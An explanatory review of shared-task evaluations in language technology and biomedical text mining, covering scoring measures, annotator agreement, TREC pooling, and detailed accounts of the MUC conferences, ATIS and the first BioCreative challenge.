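# Shared-task evaluations in language technology and biomedical text mining: what they achieved and where they failed

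## What a shared task is and how it is scored

A shared task is a research competition in which several teams build computer systems for the same defined problem and the organisers score every system on the same test data. The format is common in language technology (software that translates, searches, classifies or extracts facts from text) and in biomedical text mining, which applies such software to scientific papers and medical records. Researchers also call these events challenges, community evaluations or evaluation campaigns. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, trace the first ones to the 1980s and count 67 at three large conferences in 2020 alone. (NLP, natural language processing, is the research field behind language technology.)

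Shared tasks were meant to let research groups compare their methods. *Critical Assessment of Information Extraction Systems in Biology* (Blaschke, Hirschman and colleagues, 2003) described a field in which each group worked on its own problem, often with private data, so nobody could tell whose methods worked better. It compared this with text processing in the late 1980s, before the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) gave that field a common test. MUC was a series of US competitions in extracting facts from news reports. Supporters credit shared tasks with much of the progress that followed. Critics reply that the competitions drew researchers towards whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone could use the result. Assessing either claim requires knowing what the scores measure, which depends on how organisers build the test.

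Like a shared task, a static benchmark has a problem, a data set and a scoring rule, but it isn't tied to an event. Anyone may run it at any time and as often as they like, so a developer can keep adjusting a system until its score improves. A shared task has a deadline and test material that is new to the participants, and each team usually gets only a few attempts. In a prize contest, a company typically posts a problem, a public leaderboard ranks the entries for months or years, and money goes to whoever comes first or passes a target. The Netflix Prize, for example, offered $1 million for better predictions of film ratings. According to Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, companies that run contests tend to keep data and code private and care less about publication, while academic organisers start from a research question. These types overlap in practice, since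 many shared tasks run on leaderboard platforms and their data often become static benchmarks after the event.

### One cycle, from problem to reuse

Organisers begin by choosing a problem. For BioCreative, a series on text mining for biology, they picked jobs that database curators already did by hand (Hirschman, Yeh and colleagues, 2005, *Overview of BioCreAtIvE*). This guaranteed a practical use and meant that expert answers already existed. The choice of problem can shape a young field. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that a good shared task forces researchers to agree, at least provisionally, on what the problem is and what would count as solving it.

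Organisers then write the annotation guidelines, the rules for the people who will mark the correct answers. Most of the work is deciding how to treat awkward cases. In BioCreative, for example, "the human gene" did not count as a gene name because it names no particular gene. Organisers usually find such cases by trial annotation. *Annotating patient clinical records with syntactic chunks and named entities* describes how medical students annotated a few documents for a task in the i2b2 series on medications in hospital discharge summaries, and how the organisers revised the rules in response to their comments.

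Annotators then apply the guidelines to a body of text. Often two people mark the same passage and a third settles their disagreements. The result is the answer key, or gold standard. A key may allow more than one right answer. In BioCreative's key, for example, both "Cacna1f gene" and "Cacna1f" were correct.

The organisers divide the annotated material into training data, which participants receive with the answers, and a hidden test set. BioCreative's gene-name task had 10,000 training sentences and 5,000 test sentences. Once the teams have built their systems, the organisers traditionally send out the test texts without answers, and the teams return their systems' output. Some organisers now run the participants' programs themselves. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting false statements by large language models, participants submitted their programs and never received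 the test set.

The organisers then score every submission with the same program and publish a ranking. At a workshop afterwards, teams explain what they built and the organisers summarise what worked. Many participants care as much about the workshop papers as about their rank.

Researchers keep using the data after the workshop, so the organisers must decide whether to publish the test answers. Publishing them lets researchers study their systems' errors, but it also lets later developers tune their systems to those particular answers, a fault called overfitting. The organisers of the 2013 BioNLP tasks, on extracting biological events from papers, kept the answers secret but left an online scoring service open, according to the task site hosted by INRAE, the French agricultural research institute. In BioNLP-ST 2011, each registered user was limited to one scoring per task per day.

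### Who takes part, and why

Several parties have a stake in a shared task. The organisers want many good teams, a ranking they can defend and data that other researchers will go on using. The data producers are the annotators and the institutions that supply the texts. Some work for pay, while others, like the curators who spent several person-months judging BioCreative submissions, hope for tools that will lighten their own work. Hospitals must also protect their patients' privacy. Participants want data they could not afford to make, a fair comparison, a publication and, for the winners, recognition.

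The end users are the curators, clinicians or searchers the systems are supposedly meant for. They want software that saves time on a real job, but their opinion seldom counts towards the score. *What is SemEval evaluating?* (Wysocki, Florea and Freitas, 2020) examined 96 tasks from SemEval, a long-running series on the meaning of text, and found human judgement used as a measure only twice.

Parra Escartín and colleagues warn that organisers sometimes compete in their own tasks, even though they have seen the test data or know more about it than other teams.

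### Recall, precision, F-score and RMSE

Many tasks ask a system to find a set of items, such as all the gene names in a batch of abstracts. A returned item that matches the key is a true positive (TP). One that does not is a false positive (FP), and an item in the key that the system missed is a false negative (FN). Then:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

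Suppose the key holds 100 items and a system returns 80, of which 60 are correct. The system has missed 40 items and added 20 wrong ones. Recall is 60/100 = 0.60, precision is 60/80 = 0.75, and the F-score is (2 × 0.75 × 0.60)/(0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A cautious system with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F-score of only 0.18. By convention, the formula gives recall and precision equal weight. A curator who must not miss a paper may prefer high recall and accept more false alarms, so two systems with the same F-score can differ greatly in how well they suit that curator. The F-score is still the dominant measure. Wysocki and colleagues counted 105 uses of it in the SemEval tasks they examined, about twice as many as for either recall or precision,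 which mostly appeared alongside it.

Each formula depends on a decision about what counts as a match. If the key has "mouse synaptophysin gene" and a system returns "mouse synaptophysin", strict scoring counts both a false positive and a false negative, so the system would have done better to return nothing. In *Exploring the boundaries*, Finkel, Dingare and colleagues (2005) ran the same gene-name output through two scorers. It scored 83.2 under BioCreative's exact matching and 85.62 under the MUC scorer, which gives partial credit for a wrong boundary. Scores from different competitions are therefore hard to compare, even when both are called F-scores.

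When the output is a number, such as a predicted film rating, organisers often use the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted − true)² ]

Here n is the number of predictions and Σ means the sum over all of them. A lower RMSE is better. Four predictions that miss by 0, 1, 1 and 2 stars have squared errors of 0, 1, 1 and 4, a mean of 1.5 and an RMSE of about 1.22. The RMSE is higher than the average miss of 1 star because squaring gives the largest miss more weight.

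### When the annotators disagree

An answer key is a collection of human judgements, and competent people judge differently. To find out how differently, organisers have two annotators mark the same texts independently. For classification the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

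If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and chance alone would produce 50 agreements, their kappa is 0.60. When annotators mark names in running text, chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen (2017) point out in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* that kappa then equals the F-score of one annotator measured against the other.

Agreement can be low even among professionals. In *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005) had curators re-annotate 30 papers that a colleague had already annotated, using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. They estimated a 39% chance that two curators would choose the same term and a 43% chance that the second would choose one from a different branch of the vocabulary. They wanted to estimate a ceiling for text-mining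 systems on the same job.

Systems can score higher than the agreement between human annotators, although many researchers treat that agreement as a ceiling. Boguslav and Cohen could find no study that established such a ceiling, and they found 20 systems, in six papers, that had beaten it. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed by simulation how that can happen. Two simulated annotators applied the same rule with random variation and agreed with each other at an F-score of 0.58. A simple model trained on labels from both agreed with them at 0.67. Random variation tends to cancel out over a thousand training examples, so the model learned the common rule and applied it more consistently than either annotator had.

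Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, observes that any evaluation scored against an answer key measures only how well a system matches that key. A system loses marks when it is right and the key is wrong, and no system can appear better than the key. If two experts would have written noticeably different keys, a small gap between two systems' scores may depend on which expert's key was used.

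System rankings are more stable than the individual labels they are based on. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new annotators re-judge search results from a 2019 competition. The overlap between annotators was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the resulting system rankings had a correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings are less reliable near the top. Parry and colleagues also scored the human annotators as if they were search engines, and put a reasonable maximum at about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the first ten results are ordered. The best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80, so the collection could no longer meaningfully distinguish them from people.

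### Pooling: an answer key for a collection too large to read

That 2019 competition belonged to TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs for search technology. Its collections are too large for anyone to read in full for every query, so TREC builds its answer keys by pooling. *Test Collections*, a set of university lecture notes, describes the classic setup, in which assessors write 50 search topics and each team returns its 1,000 best documents per topic. The top 100 from each submission go into a pool, with duplicates removed. An assessor, normally the person who invented the topic, reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. Soboroff puts the labour for a typical TREC track, or sub-competition, at six contractors for two to four weeks.

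Pooling relies on many different systems searching the same collection. Soboroff notes that in the eighth TREC, a relevant document appeared in the results of 11 systems on average, and an irrelevant one in only 3. This overlap makes it less likely that every system missed a relevant document. Organisers can also match the depth of the pool to the measure. For the track behind *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), assessors judged at least the top 20 documents of each run because the main measure was calculated from only the top 20.

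Reusing the key to test a system that did not contribute to the pool can underrate that system, because any good documents it finds that nobody judged count against it. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) estimated this effect by taking one family of systems at a time and treating the documents that only it had found as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a collection of pandemic research papers, this lowered a system's nDCG@10 by up to 0.055 and reversed the order of ten pairs of systems. On another collection it reversed none.

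Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues showed in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that the problem gets worse as collections grow, because a pool of fixed depth covers a smaller share of the documents. TREC's Deep Learning track had a related problem in 2021, when there were so many relevant documents that the organisers ran out of judging resources. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that the resulting answer key leaves too much uncertainty to score new systems.

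### The main series

Most of the series below deal with text. CASP, which covers protein structure, is included because biologists already knew it. Yeh, Morgan and colleagues (2005) cite it in *BioCreAtIvE Task 1A*, alongside MUC and TREC, as an example of what a challenge evaluation can do.

| Series | First year | What the systems do |
|---|---|---|
| MUC (Message Understanding Conference) | 1987 (last held 1998) | Fill structured records from military messages and news |
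| TREC (Text Retrieval Conference) | 1992 | Search large document collections |
| CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) | 1994 | Predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins |
| SemEval | 1998, as Senseval | Interpret meaning, from word senses to sentiment |
| BioCreative | 2004 | Find genes, chemicals and their relations in papers, often to help database curators |
| WMT (now the Conference on Machine Translation) | 2006 | Translate text |
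| i2b2, continued as n2c2 from 2018 | 2006 | Extract information from clinical records |
| BioNLP Shared Task | 2009 | Extract structured biological events from papers |
| BioASQ | 2013 | Index biomedical papers and answer questions from them |

SemEval grew from 62 teams in 2012 to 646 in 2019, according to Wysocki and colleagues. Most of the 2019 teams worked on sentiment analysis, the classification of opinions and emotions in text. Shared tasks have remained in use since large language models arrived. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) identified 527 papers by participants in SemEval, TREC and WMT tasks held from 2023 to 2025.

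## MUC-6 and the case that a common test advances a field

Before 1987, researchers who wrote software to understand text had almost no formal way of testing it. They ran it on examples, sometimes ones they had made up themselves, and fixed whatever went wrong. Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman (1993), in *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems*, point out that the field had no notion of a hidden test set. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) introduced one. A US Navy laboratory in San Diego ran the conferences with support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The sixth, MUC-6, provides some of the best evidence that shared tasks advance a field.

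Supporters argue that a common test turns a vague aim into a defined problem. Researchers wanted software that understood text, but in *Session 3* (1994), Hirschman asked how a system could demonstrate that it had understood anything. The only way she could see at the time was to give it a task, such as answering questions about flights, and check its answers. Whoever writes such a test must decide what counts as a right answer, and entrants must accept that decision.

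A common test also makes results comparable between groups, but Hirschman thought it might be even more useful within a single group. Developers who can score their system quickly after each change can see whether the change helped, and can also tune the software automatically to raise the score.

The tests also leave useful things behind. In *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, Hirschman and Thompson credit them with collections of annotated text and speech, scoring methods, and conferences that drew growing numbers of researchers. They also report that the word error rate in speech recognition had halved every two years for six years. This shows that systems improved while the tests were running, but not how fast they would have improved without the tests.

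Common tests also appealed to sponsors. Funding for the field collapsed after the artificial intelligence boom of the late 1970s. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), the programme manager Charles Wayne revived funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and no other kind of programme could have won American money at the time.

### From ship sightings to joint ventures

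At MUC-1, in 1987, six groups received ten short naval messages about ship sightings and engagements, then tried their systems on two new ones at the conference. Each group recorded the information in its own format, and nobody scored the output. The participants asked for a specific task next time and a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In 1989, the organisers of MUC-2 gave participants a template, a form with labelled blanks called slots. Systems had to complete one template for each relevant event in a text. The template had 10 slots, including the type of event, who carried it out, when and where it happened, and its effect. The organisers chose recall and precision as the main measures. Eight groups took part, but each scored its own output by hand, and they applied the guidelines so differently that everyone saw the need for a stricter procedure.

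MUC-3, in 1991, was much larger. The texts were news reports about terrorism in Latin America, the template had 18 slots, and participants received 1,300 training documents and a scoring program. Systems also had to judge which events counted as terrorism. One report from Medellín described an attack on a bank, dynamite thrown at a police station and a bomb in a restaurant. The correct output had templates for only the bank and the restaurant, because the task's definition excluded attacks on the police. The leading systems among the 15 found 40–50% of the information, with 55–65% precision.

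MUC-4 kept the same subject as MUC-3 in 1992, so the organisers could measure progress fairly. They converted the MUC-3 output to the new 24-slot format and rescored it by the new rules. All but one of the returning systems had improved, typically by about ten points of F-score. Chinchor and colleagues were still reluctant to say how far the whole field had advanced, because they didn't know how much the difficulty of such messages varied from one batch to the next.

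The task became far more complicated in 1993 with MUC-5, which covered two subjects, international joint ventures and microchip manufacture, each in English and Japanese. The joint-venture task required 11 templates with 47 slots between them, and its instructions ran to more than 40 pages. The template for an event pointed to a separate template for each participant, because a single flat form works badly when an event has several participants and the user wants a few facts about each.

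But each detail the task required, while making the resulting database more useful, also meant more programming for every team. Grishman and Sundheim, in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, reprint a sample article about a Japanese sports company setting up a golf-club factory in Taiwan. The company owned 75% of the venture, a local firm 15%, and a trading house the rest. A system had to calculate that the rest was 10%, give the venture's capital with a standard currency code, and classify golf clubs under the right two-digit industry number.

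The best MUC-5 system achieved 57% recall and 64% precision. Trained analysts did much better. Sundheim and Chinchor's *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences* describes a study of the English joint-venture task in which the best of four analysts reached 82% recall and 84% precision. About half of the disagreement among the analysts came from mistakes, and most of the rest came from gaps in the guidelines and legitimate differences of interpretation.

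### Why the organisers started again

Most teams had spent about six months preparing for MUC-5, some longer. Grishman and Sundheim, in *Message Understanding Conference*, a short history of the series, call some of the results impressive but ask how many real applications could justify six months or more of work by one or several developers. Much of that work was useful only for the MUC-5 templates, so it wasn't clear whether the teams were getting better at processing language or only at filling in those templates.

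Adapting systems to a new subject was already a problem at MUC-3. The typical team needed 10 or 11 person-months to prepare, and Chinchor and colleagues warned that the effort of moving a system to a new subject might do more than low recall to keep the technology out of use. By the end, the developers did not want to spend another year adapting their systems to another subject.

In December 1993 DARPA brought researchers and government officials together to set goals for MUC-6. They wanted to show that some components of information extraction were already useful on any subject. They wanted systems to be portable, so that developers could quickly adapt them to a new kind of event. They also wanted to encourage deeper understanding of language, because many systems relied on matching local patterns of words.

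The planning committee, chaired by Ralph Grishman of New York University, turned these goals into separate tasks, and teams could choose which to enter. This work took nearly two years. Volunteers marked up newspaper articles to test the task definitions, and the committee dropped two proposed tests of deeper understanding. Ten groups then took part in a full rehearsal in April 1995. The four remaining tasks were as follows.

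- **Named entity:** mark every name of a person, organisation or place, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages.
- **Coreference:** link the phrases that refer to the same thing, such as a company's full name, its initials and a later "it".
- **Template element:** collect the basic facts about each person and organisation in one record, wherever they appear in the article.
- **Scenario template:** extract a particular kind of event and connect it to the people and organisations involved.

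The committee invented the named entity task and deliberately kept it modest. In a sentence about one advertising executive meeting another to discuss an acquisition, a system had to tag "Mr. Dooner" and "Martin Puris" as people, "Ammirati & Puris" and "McCann" as organisations, and "$400 million" as money. It could ignore product names and relative dates such as "last week".

The template element task required systems to find names and combine the details about each entity into a single record. For a passage that mentioned both Coca-Cola and "Coke headquarters in Atlanta", the record had to contain the name Coca-Cola, the alias Coke, the type "company", the city and the country. The committee standardised these records so that teams could reuse the same code for any kind of event.

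### What a filled template looks like

The MUC-6 scenario was executive succession, or who was taking or leaving which senior job at which company. One test article described changes at the advertising agency McCann. It mentioned in passing that the agency had hired Peter Kim from J. Walter Thompson, part of WPP Group, the previous September. The correct template contained this information:

| Slot | Correct answer |
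|---|---|
| Organisation with the post | McCann |
| Post | "vice chairman, chief strategy officer, world-wide" |
| Reason for the vacancy | other or unknown |
| Person | Peter Kim |
| Moving in or out | in |
| Already in the job | yes |
| Other organisation | J. Walter Thompson |
| Relation to the other organisation | outside organisation |

A person reading the article would fill this in without much thought, but it was hard for a program. This was partly because the sentence about Kim doesn't name his new employer, McCann, which appears in the sentence before. Sundheim, in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, reports that only two systems produced anything recognisable as this event. Many systems did not treat "hired" as a sign that somebody had taken a new job. The best attempt listed Kim as vice chairman of WPP Group, the parent of the company he had left, and gave no previous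 employer.

### The results

Sixteen groups took part in the formal test in September 1995. The table shows the recall and precision of the system with the highest F-score on each task, and the score of one human annotator measured against another.

| Task | Groups | Top system's recall | Top system's precision | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 15 | 96% | 97% | F-score of 97 |
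| Template element | 11 | 75% | 86% | F-score of 93 |
| Coreference | 7 | 59% | 72% | 80% recall, 82% precision |
| Scenario template | 9 | 47% | 70% | about 83% |

The organisers named no overall winner for coreference. The figures in the table are for SRI International, a research institute in California, which had the highest F-score, about 65. The University of Manitoba had higher recall but lower precision than SRI, at 63% for both.

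Named entities were the clear success. The best system, from the company SRA, had an F-score of 96.42, against 96.68 for the human annotators. Seven of the 15 groups had at least one system above 90. SRA's system did not depend heavily on long lists of known names, losing three points of recall and one of precision in what appears to have been a run without them. Sundheim, in *The Message Understanding Conferences*, concluded that identifying names was "largely a solved problem".

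The difficulty began with template elements. The best result for records of people was 95% recall and 95% precision, but organisations were harder because their records also needed a location and a description. The best system on descriptions had only 38% recall and 51% precision. A description can be far from the name it belongs to, and the scoring program gave no credit for a partly correct one. Some errors were more basic. In the McCann article, six of the eleven systems counted mistook the firm J. Walter Thompson for a person.

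Low coreference scores are harder to interpret, because the organisers had trouble defining the task. They marked more than a tenth of the links in the answer key as optional, and the two annotators disagreed on about a fifth of them. Grishman and Sundheim admit that defining the task took much of the effort, and that they should have expected this after centuries of philosophical argument about reference. Systems handled names and pronouns fairly well but struggled with ordinary noun phrases such as "the agency".

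### Four weeks to learn a new subject

To test portability, the organisers kept the executive-succession scenario secret until the beginning of September. Teams had four weeks to adapt their systems. They then received the test articles and had to return their results by the end of that week. In earlier conferences, the task had been public for months.

The best F-score on the MUC-6 scenario task was 56.4. The best scores on the four MUC-5 tasks had ranged from 49.2 to 60.1, and three of them were lower than the new result. Teams had therefore matched in about a month what had earlier taken half a year. Grishman and Sundheim had set out to show that developers could build an effective extraction system in a few weeks, and they considered that goal met.

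The comparison somewhat overstates how well the MUC-6 systems did. The succession template was much simpler than the joint-venture ones, and nobody measured how much easier it made the task. Teams had prepared their code for people and organisations in advance, and those records held about a quarter of the information that the scenario answers required. Eight of the nine teams also included veterans of MUC-5. The test showed that experienced developers with prepared components could quickly reach the old level of performance on a simpler template. This was still a gain, because the committee had wanted teams to build reusable components.

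According to Grishman and Sundheim, however, customers wanted systems that someone less expert than the developer could adapt in hours, or at most a few days. Grishman and Sundheim did not know how a future MUC could test this, since most teams had needed several days just to study the instructions and the sample articles.

The scenario ranking also deserves little weight. Sundheim notes that two systems could score up to 15 points apart without a statistically significant difference, and that the test clearly distinguished at most two levels of performance. Grishman's group at New York University had the highest score. This is the kind of overlap between organiser and competitor that Parra Escartín and colleagues warn about, although annotators at the Navy laboratory and the contractor SAIC wrote the answer keys.

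### One newspaper

All the test texts came from the *Wall Street Journal*, a limit Grishman and Sundheim mention when they report the named entity results. They had considered using several news sources but decided that different formats would add too much complication for teams already facing several new tasks.

The named entity test was also small. Its 30 articles came from a set chosen mainly for the succession task, so business news dominated. They contained no clock times to tag and very few percentages. The newspaper's careful use of capital letters helped the systems too. When SRA ran its system on the same articles in all capitals, recall fell to 85% and precision to 89%, a loss of nearly ten points of F-score. This was a realistic condition, since the texts of the first four MUCs had all been in capitals.

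The MUC-6 name-finding results show only that the systems could find names in well-edited American business news about as accurately as people could. Grishman and Sundheim saw little point in repeating the task under the same rules and suggested using a more varied collection, text without capitals, and other languages.

### Hirschman's lessons from MUC and ATIS

Lynette Hirschman worked on both MUC and ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, a series of US tests for spoken language. In ATIS a person asked aloud about flights, and a system had to understand the question and fetch the answer from an airline database. The series illustrates how a test can make a vague aim workable. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues explain in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* that the field had no accepted way of writing down what a sentence means. The participating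 groups decided it would be far easier to agree on the right database answer than on a theory of meaning.

They still had to settle what people meant by phrases such as "red-eye flight" and "mid-afternoon". They wrote these decisions down in a document that grew to only about ten pages, though it drew on some 10,000 spoken requests. Two new groups were able to join the November 1992 evaluation because the procedure was explicit. Five groups shared the work of recording and collected about 14,000 utterances, from a wider range of speakers and situations than a single site could have provided.

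The scoring had odd effects, though. If a system mistook "Tuesday" for "Wednesday" and every flight ran daily, the database answer was the same and the system got full credit. A system that asked the user a sensible question in return always lost marks, because only database answers could be scored as correct. Speed did not affect the score. Several groups had begun to build one version for demonstrations and another for the test, which suggests the score was no longer a good guide to what a user would want.

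The organisers responded by trying a test with live users in October 1992. Each site had eight people solve four travel problems, and evaluators looked at whether they succeeded, how long they took and how satisfied they were. The test captured much that the database scoring missed but made comparison harder. The users differed from site to site, some did not follow the instructions, and some travel problems caused serious trouble for every system.

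Chinchor and colleagues found that testing whole systems at MUC-3 gave a good snapshot of the field but could not show which technique was responsible for a good result. The scores also did not reliably predict later performance, because several teams were still improving every week when the deadline arrived. A low score could mean a late start or a small budget rather than a poor method. The workshop made the results easier to interpret, because teams had to describe their systems in detail and explain what had failed.

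Hirschman estimated that one ATIS evaluation took more than five person-years of work by organisers, annotators and participating groups, or at least $500,000. She argued that such an expensive test should serve a broad range of research interests and not favour any one theory, since that would put new approaches at a disadvantage.

Hirschman and Thompson add that the tests take time away from the research they are supposed to promote, and that strong emphasis on scores can make researchers avoid risks. Sundheim and Chinchor had seen something similar in MUC, where teams needed discipline to resist quick fixes that would get them through the next evaluation. Even so, Chinchor and colleagues report that developers, organisers and observers all thought MUC-3 had been worth the very large effort. Most of these accounts come from people who ran or advised the evaluations, which makes their praise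 less independent but their criticisms more persuasive.

### Named entities after MUC-6

When Grishman and Sundheim wrote their history of MUC-6, a couple of the named entity recognition systems were already commercial products, and government agencies were incorporating several others into their own software. Sundheim says that the MUC-6 results mainly documented what people in the field already strongly suspected, and that commercial products could by then identify the same kinds of names. The test added a shared definition, a public measurement and an annotated collection that newcomers could use.

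An evaluation in the spring of 1996 extended the task to languages other than English, and two further US government series later took it up, Automatic Content Extraction from 1999 to 2008 and Knowledge Base Population from 2009. Xu, in *Biography of Ralph Grishman and some early history of Information Extraction*, credits MUC-6 with defining the tasks that information extraction researchers still work on, and in 2024 described named entity recognition and coreference as standard. Xu worked in Grishman's group, but the later evaluations support the point.

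The methods changed while the task stayed recognisable. Earlier developers had written rules by hand to tag names, but by the end of the 1990s, researchers at the company BBN and in Grishman's group had built systems that learned to tag them from annotated text.

Extracting whole events was more difficult. Hirschman, Mariani and colleagues observed in *Evaluation and Assessment Techniques*, a review from the late 1990s, that recall on the MUC scenario tasks seemed to have levelled off at around 60%, although the tasks had become harder over the years.

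Names were harder to recognize in some domains than in others. Under the MUC scorer, the gene-name system that Finkel and colleagues built almost a decade later scored about 11 points lower than the best MUC-6 system had on business news.

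## BioCreative and the reviewers' verdict on biomedical challenges

Public databases hold much of what biologists know about genes and proteins. Most of it gets there through biocuration, in which experts read papers and enter the findings by hand. By 2003 many research groups were writing software to help. Blaschke and colleagues pointed out that without a common test, nobody could tell how well this software would perform in a real application. They credited MUC with showing which techniques worked on news reports and with producing a standard sequence of processing steps and a set of shared tools. They hoped a similar contest would do the same for biology.

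In 2002 the KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, set a task on picking out papers for FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, and TREC was starting a genomics track. These efforts were smaller than BioCreative, which covered more of the curator's job. BioCreative's organisers modelled it on CASP, the protein-structure contest, and cared more about comparing methods than about who won. Twenty-seven groups from ten countries took part, and the workshop met in Granada in March 2004.

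### Finding gene names

Task 1A was the biological version of MUC-6's named entity test. Systems marked every gene or protein name in single sentences from paper abstracts. Fly geneticists have named genes *canoe*, *period*, *vein* and *inflated*, so a program can't reliably recognize a gene name by its spelling. Other names are closer to descriptions, such as "hereditary non-polyposis colorectal cancer (hnpcc) tumor suppressor genes".

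Four of the fifteen teams that entered had F-scores above 0.80. The best score, about 0.83, was ten points below the best MUC-6 result for organisation names. *BioCreAtIvE Task 1A* attributes roughly half of that gap to the length of the names. Gene names in the test averaged 2.09 words, against 1.69 for organisations, and a longer name gives a system more chances to get a boundary wrong. The organisers modelled this by assuming that a system gets one-word names right at some rate E and n-word names right at the rate Eⁿ. To reproduce the observed scores, E had to be 0.91 for genes and 0.955 for organisations. At 0.91, a system would get only 69% of four-word names right. The organisers called the model crude, partly because it treats an F-score as a simple success rate.

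They suspected that inconsistent annotation explained much of the rest. The biologists who marked the sentences had only a page or two of instructions, and nobody had formally measured how often they agreed. In the training data, for example, the word "pathway" after a gene name counted as an acceptable part of the name in 11 cases but not in 12 others, which left programs no consistent rule to learn.

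These inconsistencies also make the top of the ranking hard to interpret. A partial review of the test set changed 25 of 6,000 answers, or 0.4%. The first and second teams were 0.6 points apart, and the second and third were 0.2 points apart. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The contest also did not identify a winning technique. All four leading teams used some form of Markov model, a statistical method that labels each word partly based on the labels around it. But they used different versions, gave them different information and added their own steps for correcting the output. The organisers thought these additions could matter as much as the main method. Outside word lists and databases made surprisingly little difference to the better systems, two points at most.

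### Linking names to database records

Task 1B tested normalisation, which means identifying the gene that a name refers to. Without this step, a gene name is of limited use to a database. For each abstract, a system had to list the database identifiers of the genes mentioned. There were separate tests for yeast, fruit flies and mice, and the organisers supplied a dictionary of gene names and synonyms for each species.

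The organisers produced the training data with little effort by taking the gene lists that curators had already made from whole papers and automatically removing any gene not found in the abstract. The resulting lists contained 86% of the genes they should have for yeast, but only 55% for mice. The organisers carefully corrected the much smaller test sets.

Eight groups took part. The best F-scores were 0.92 for yeast, 0.82 for flies and 0.79 for mice. Yeast researchers follow regular naming conventions. Fly genes share names with each other and with ordinary English words, and mouse genes often have long names. Hirschman and colleagues concluded that such tools might be ready for use in curation, at least for species like yeast. They added that real curation is often harder than the test, because a paper may discuss several species and the same name can belong to a different gene in each.

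The organisers had meant name-finding to be a building block for this task, and three teams tried to use it that way, one of them successfully. The other two found that matching names against the dictionary easily produced many false answers, because several genes can share a synonym. A team from Pennsylvania, one of the four that scored above 0.80 on name-finding, also found its name-finder less accurate on yeast and fly genes and left it out. A team from Edinburgh and Stanford recovered some of the missing genes by retraining its system on the noisier Task 1B data, using fewer clues.

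### The Gene Ontology task

Task 2 came closer to the difficult part of a curator's job, which is recording what a protein does. Curators do this with terms from the Gene Ontology, which then had more than 15,000 terms in three branches, covering where in the cell a protein is found, what it does at the molecular level, and which larger biological processes it takes part in. The nine teams that entered trained their systems on 803 full articles and were tested on 212 others.

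In the first part, a system received an article, a protein and a term that a curator had assigned, and had to return a passage that justified the assignment. In the second part, it received only the article, the protein and the number of terms to find in each branch, and had to return both the terms and the supporting passages. A third part, on choosing relevant papers, attracted few entries and was technically hard to judge, so the organisers did not evaluate it in time for the workshop.

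*Evaluation of BioCreAtIvE assessment of task 2* (Blaschke, Leon and colleagues, 2005) reports that the most productive run in the first part correctly answered 303 of 1,076 requests, with a precision of 0.29. The most cautious run had a precision of 0.80 but found only 36 correct passages, about 3% of the number requested. A curator could have trusted most of its answers but would still have had to find nearly all the passages alone. In the second part, 422 of the teams' 5,258 predictions were completely correct.

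The run with 303 correct answers came from a team that included Alfonso Valencia, who was also one of the task's two organisers. The next team had 301. Curators at a separate institute judged the answers, which offers some protection against bias.

### Why the task went badly

The evidence for a protein's function is often spread over several sentences. One article stated that calmodulin, a calcium-binding protein, binds to all the RGS proteins tested, and listed RGS16 among them. A later sentence described how "RGS proteins" regulate a kind of cell signalling, without mentioning RGS16. To link RGS16 to that signalling, a system had to use the earlier sentence to identify it as an RGS protein. In a harder case, the article linked a receptor to a signalling pathway and said elsewhere that a protein binds to that receptor. Readers had to infer the protein's connection to the pathway.

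Errors also compound when a task has several steps. Hirschman and colleagues broke the first part into three: finding the protein, recognising the term, and connecting the two correctly. A system that gets each step right 70% of the time gets all three right about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), close to the roughly 30% that the leading systems achieved.

The training data were poorly suited as well. They showed which terms a curator had drawn from an article but not which passages supported them. Systems that depended on learning from examples did worse than others, according to Blaschke, Leon and colleagues. Many terms in the test had never appeared in training, and the Gene Ontology listed few synonyms for them. Short, concrete terms were easier. Systems got 35% of their answers right for locations in the cell, where the terms averaged two words, but only 23% for biological processes,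 where they averaged 3.6.

The curators also prepared the test differently from how they usually worked. They normally started from a protein and looked for papers about it. For the test they started from an article and recorded everything they could find, so the test included terms they might otherwise have passed over. Camon and colleagues found that even the curators often chose different terms for the same paper.

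### What it cost the curators

The passages had no answer key, so people had to read what the systems returned. The first part alone produced 15,992 passages, and three curators from the Gene Ontology Annotation team at the European Bioinformatics Institute spent several months judging the submissions. For each passage, they rated the protein and the term separately as correct, too general to be useful, or wrong.

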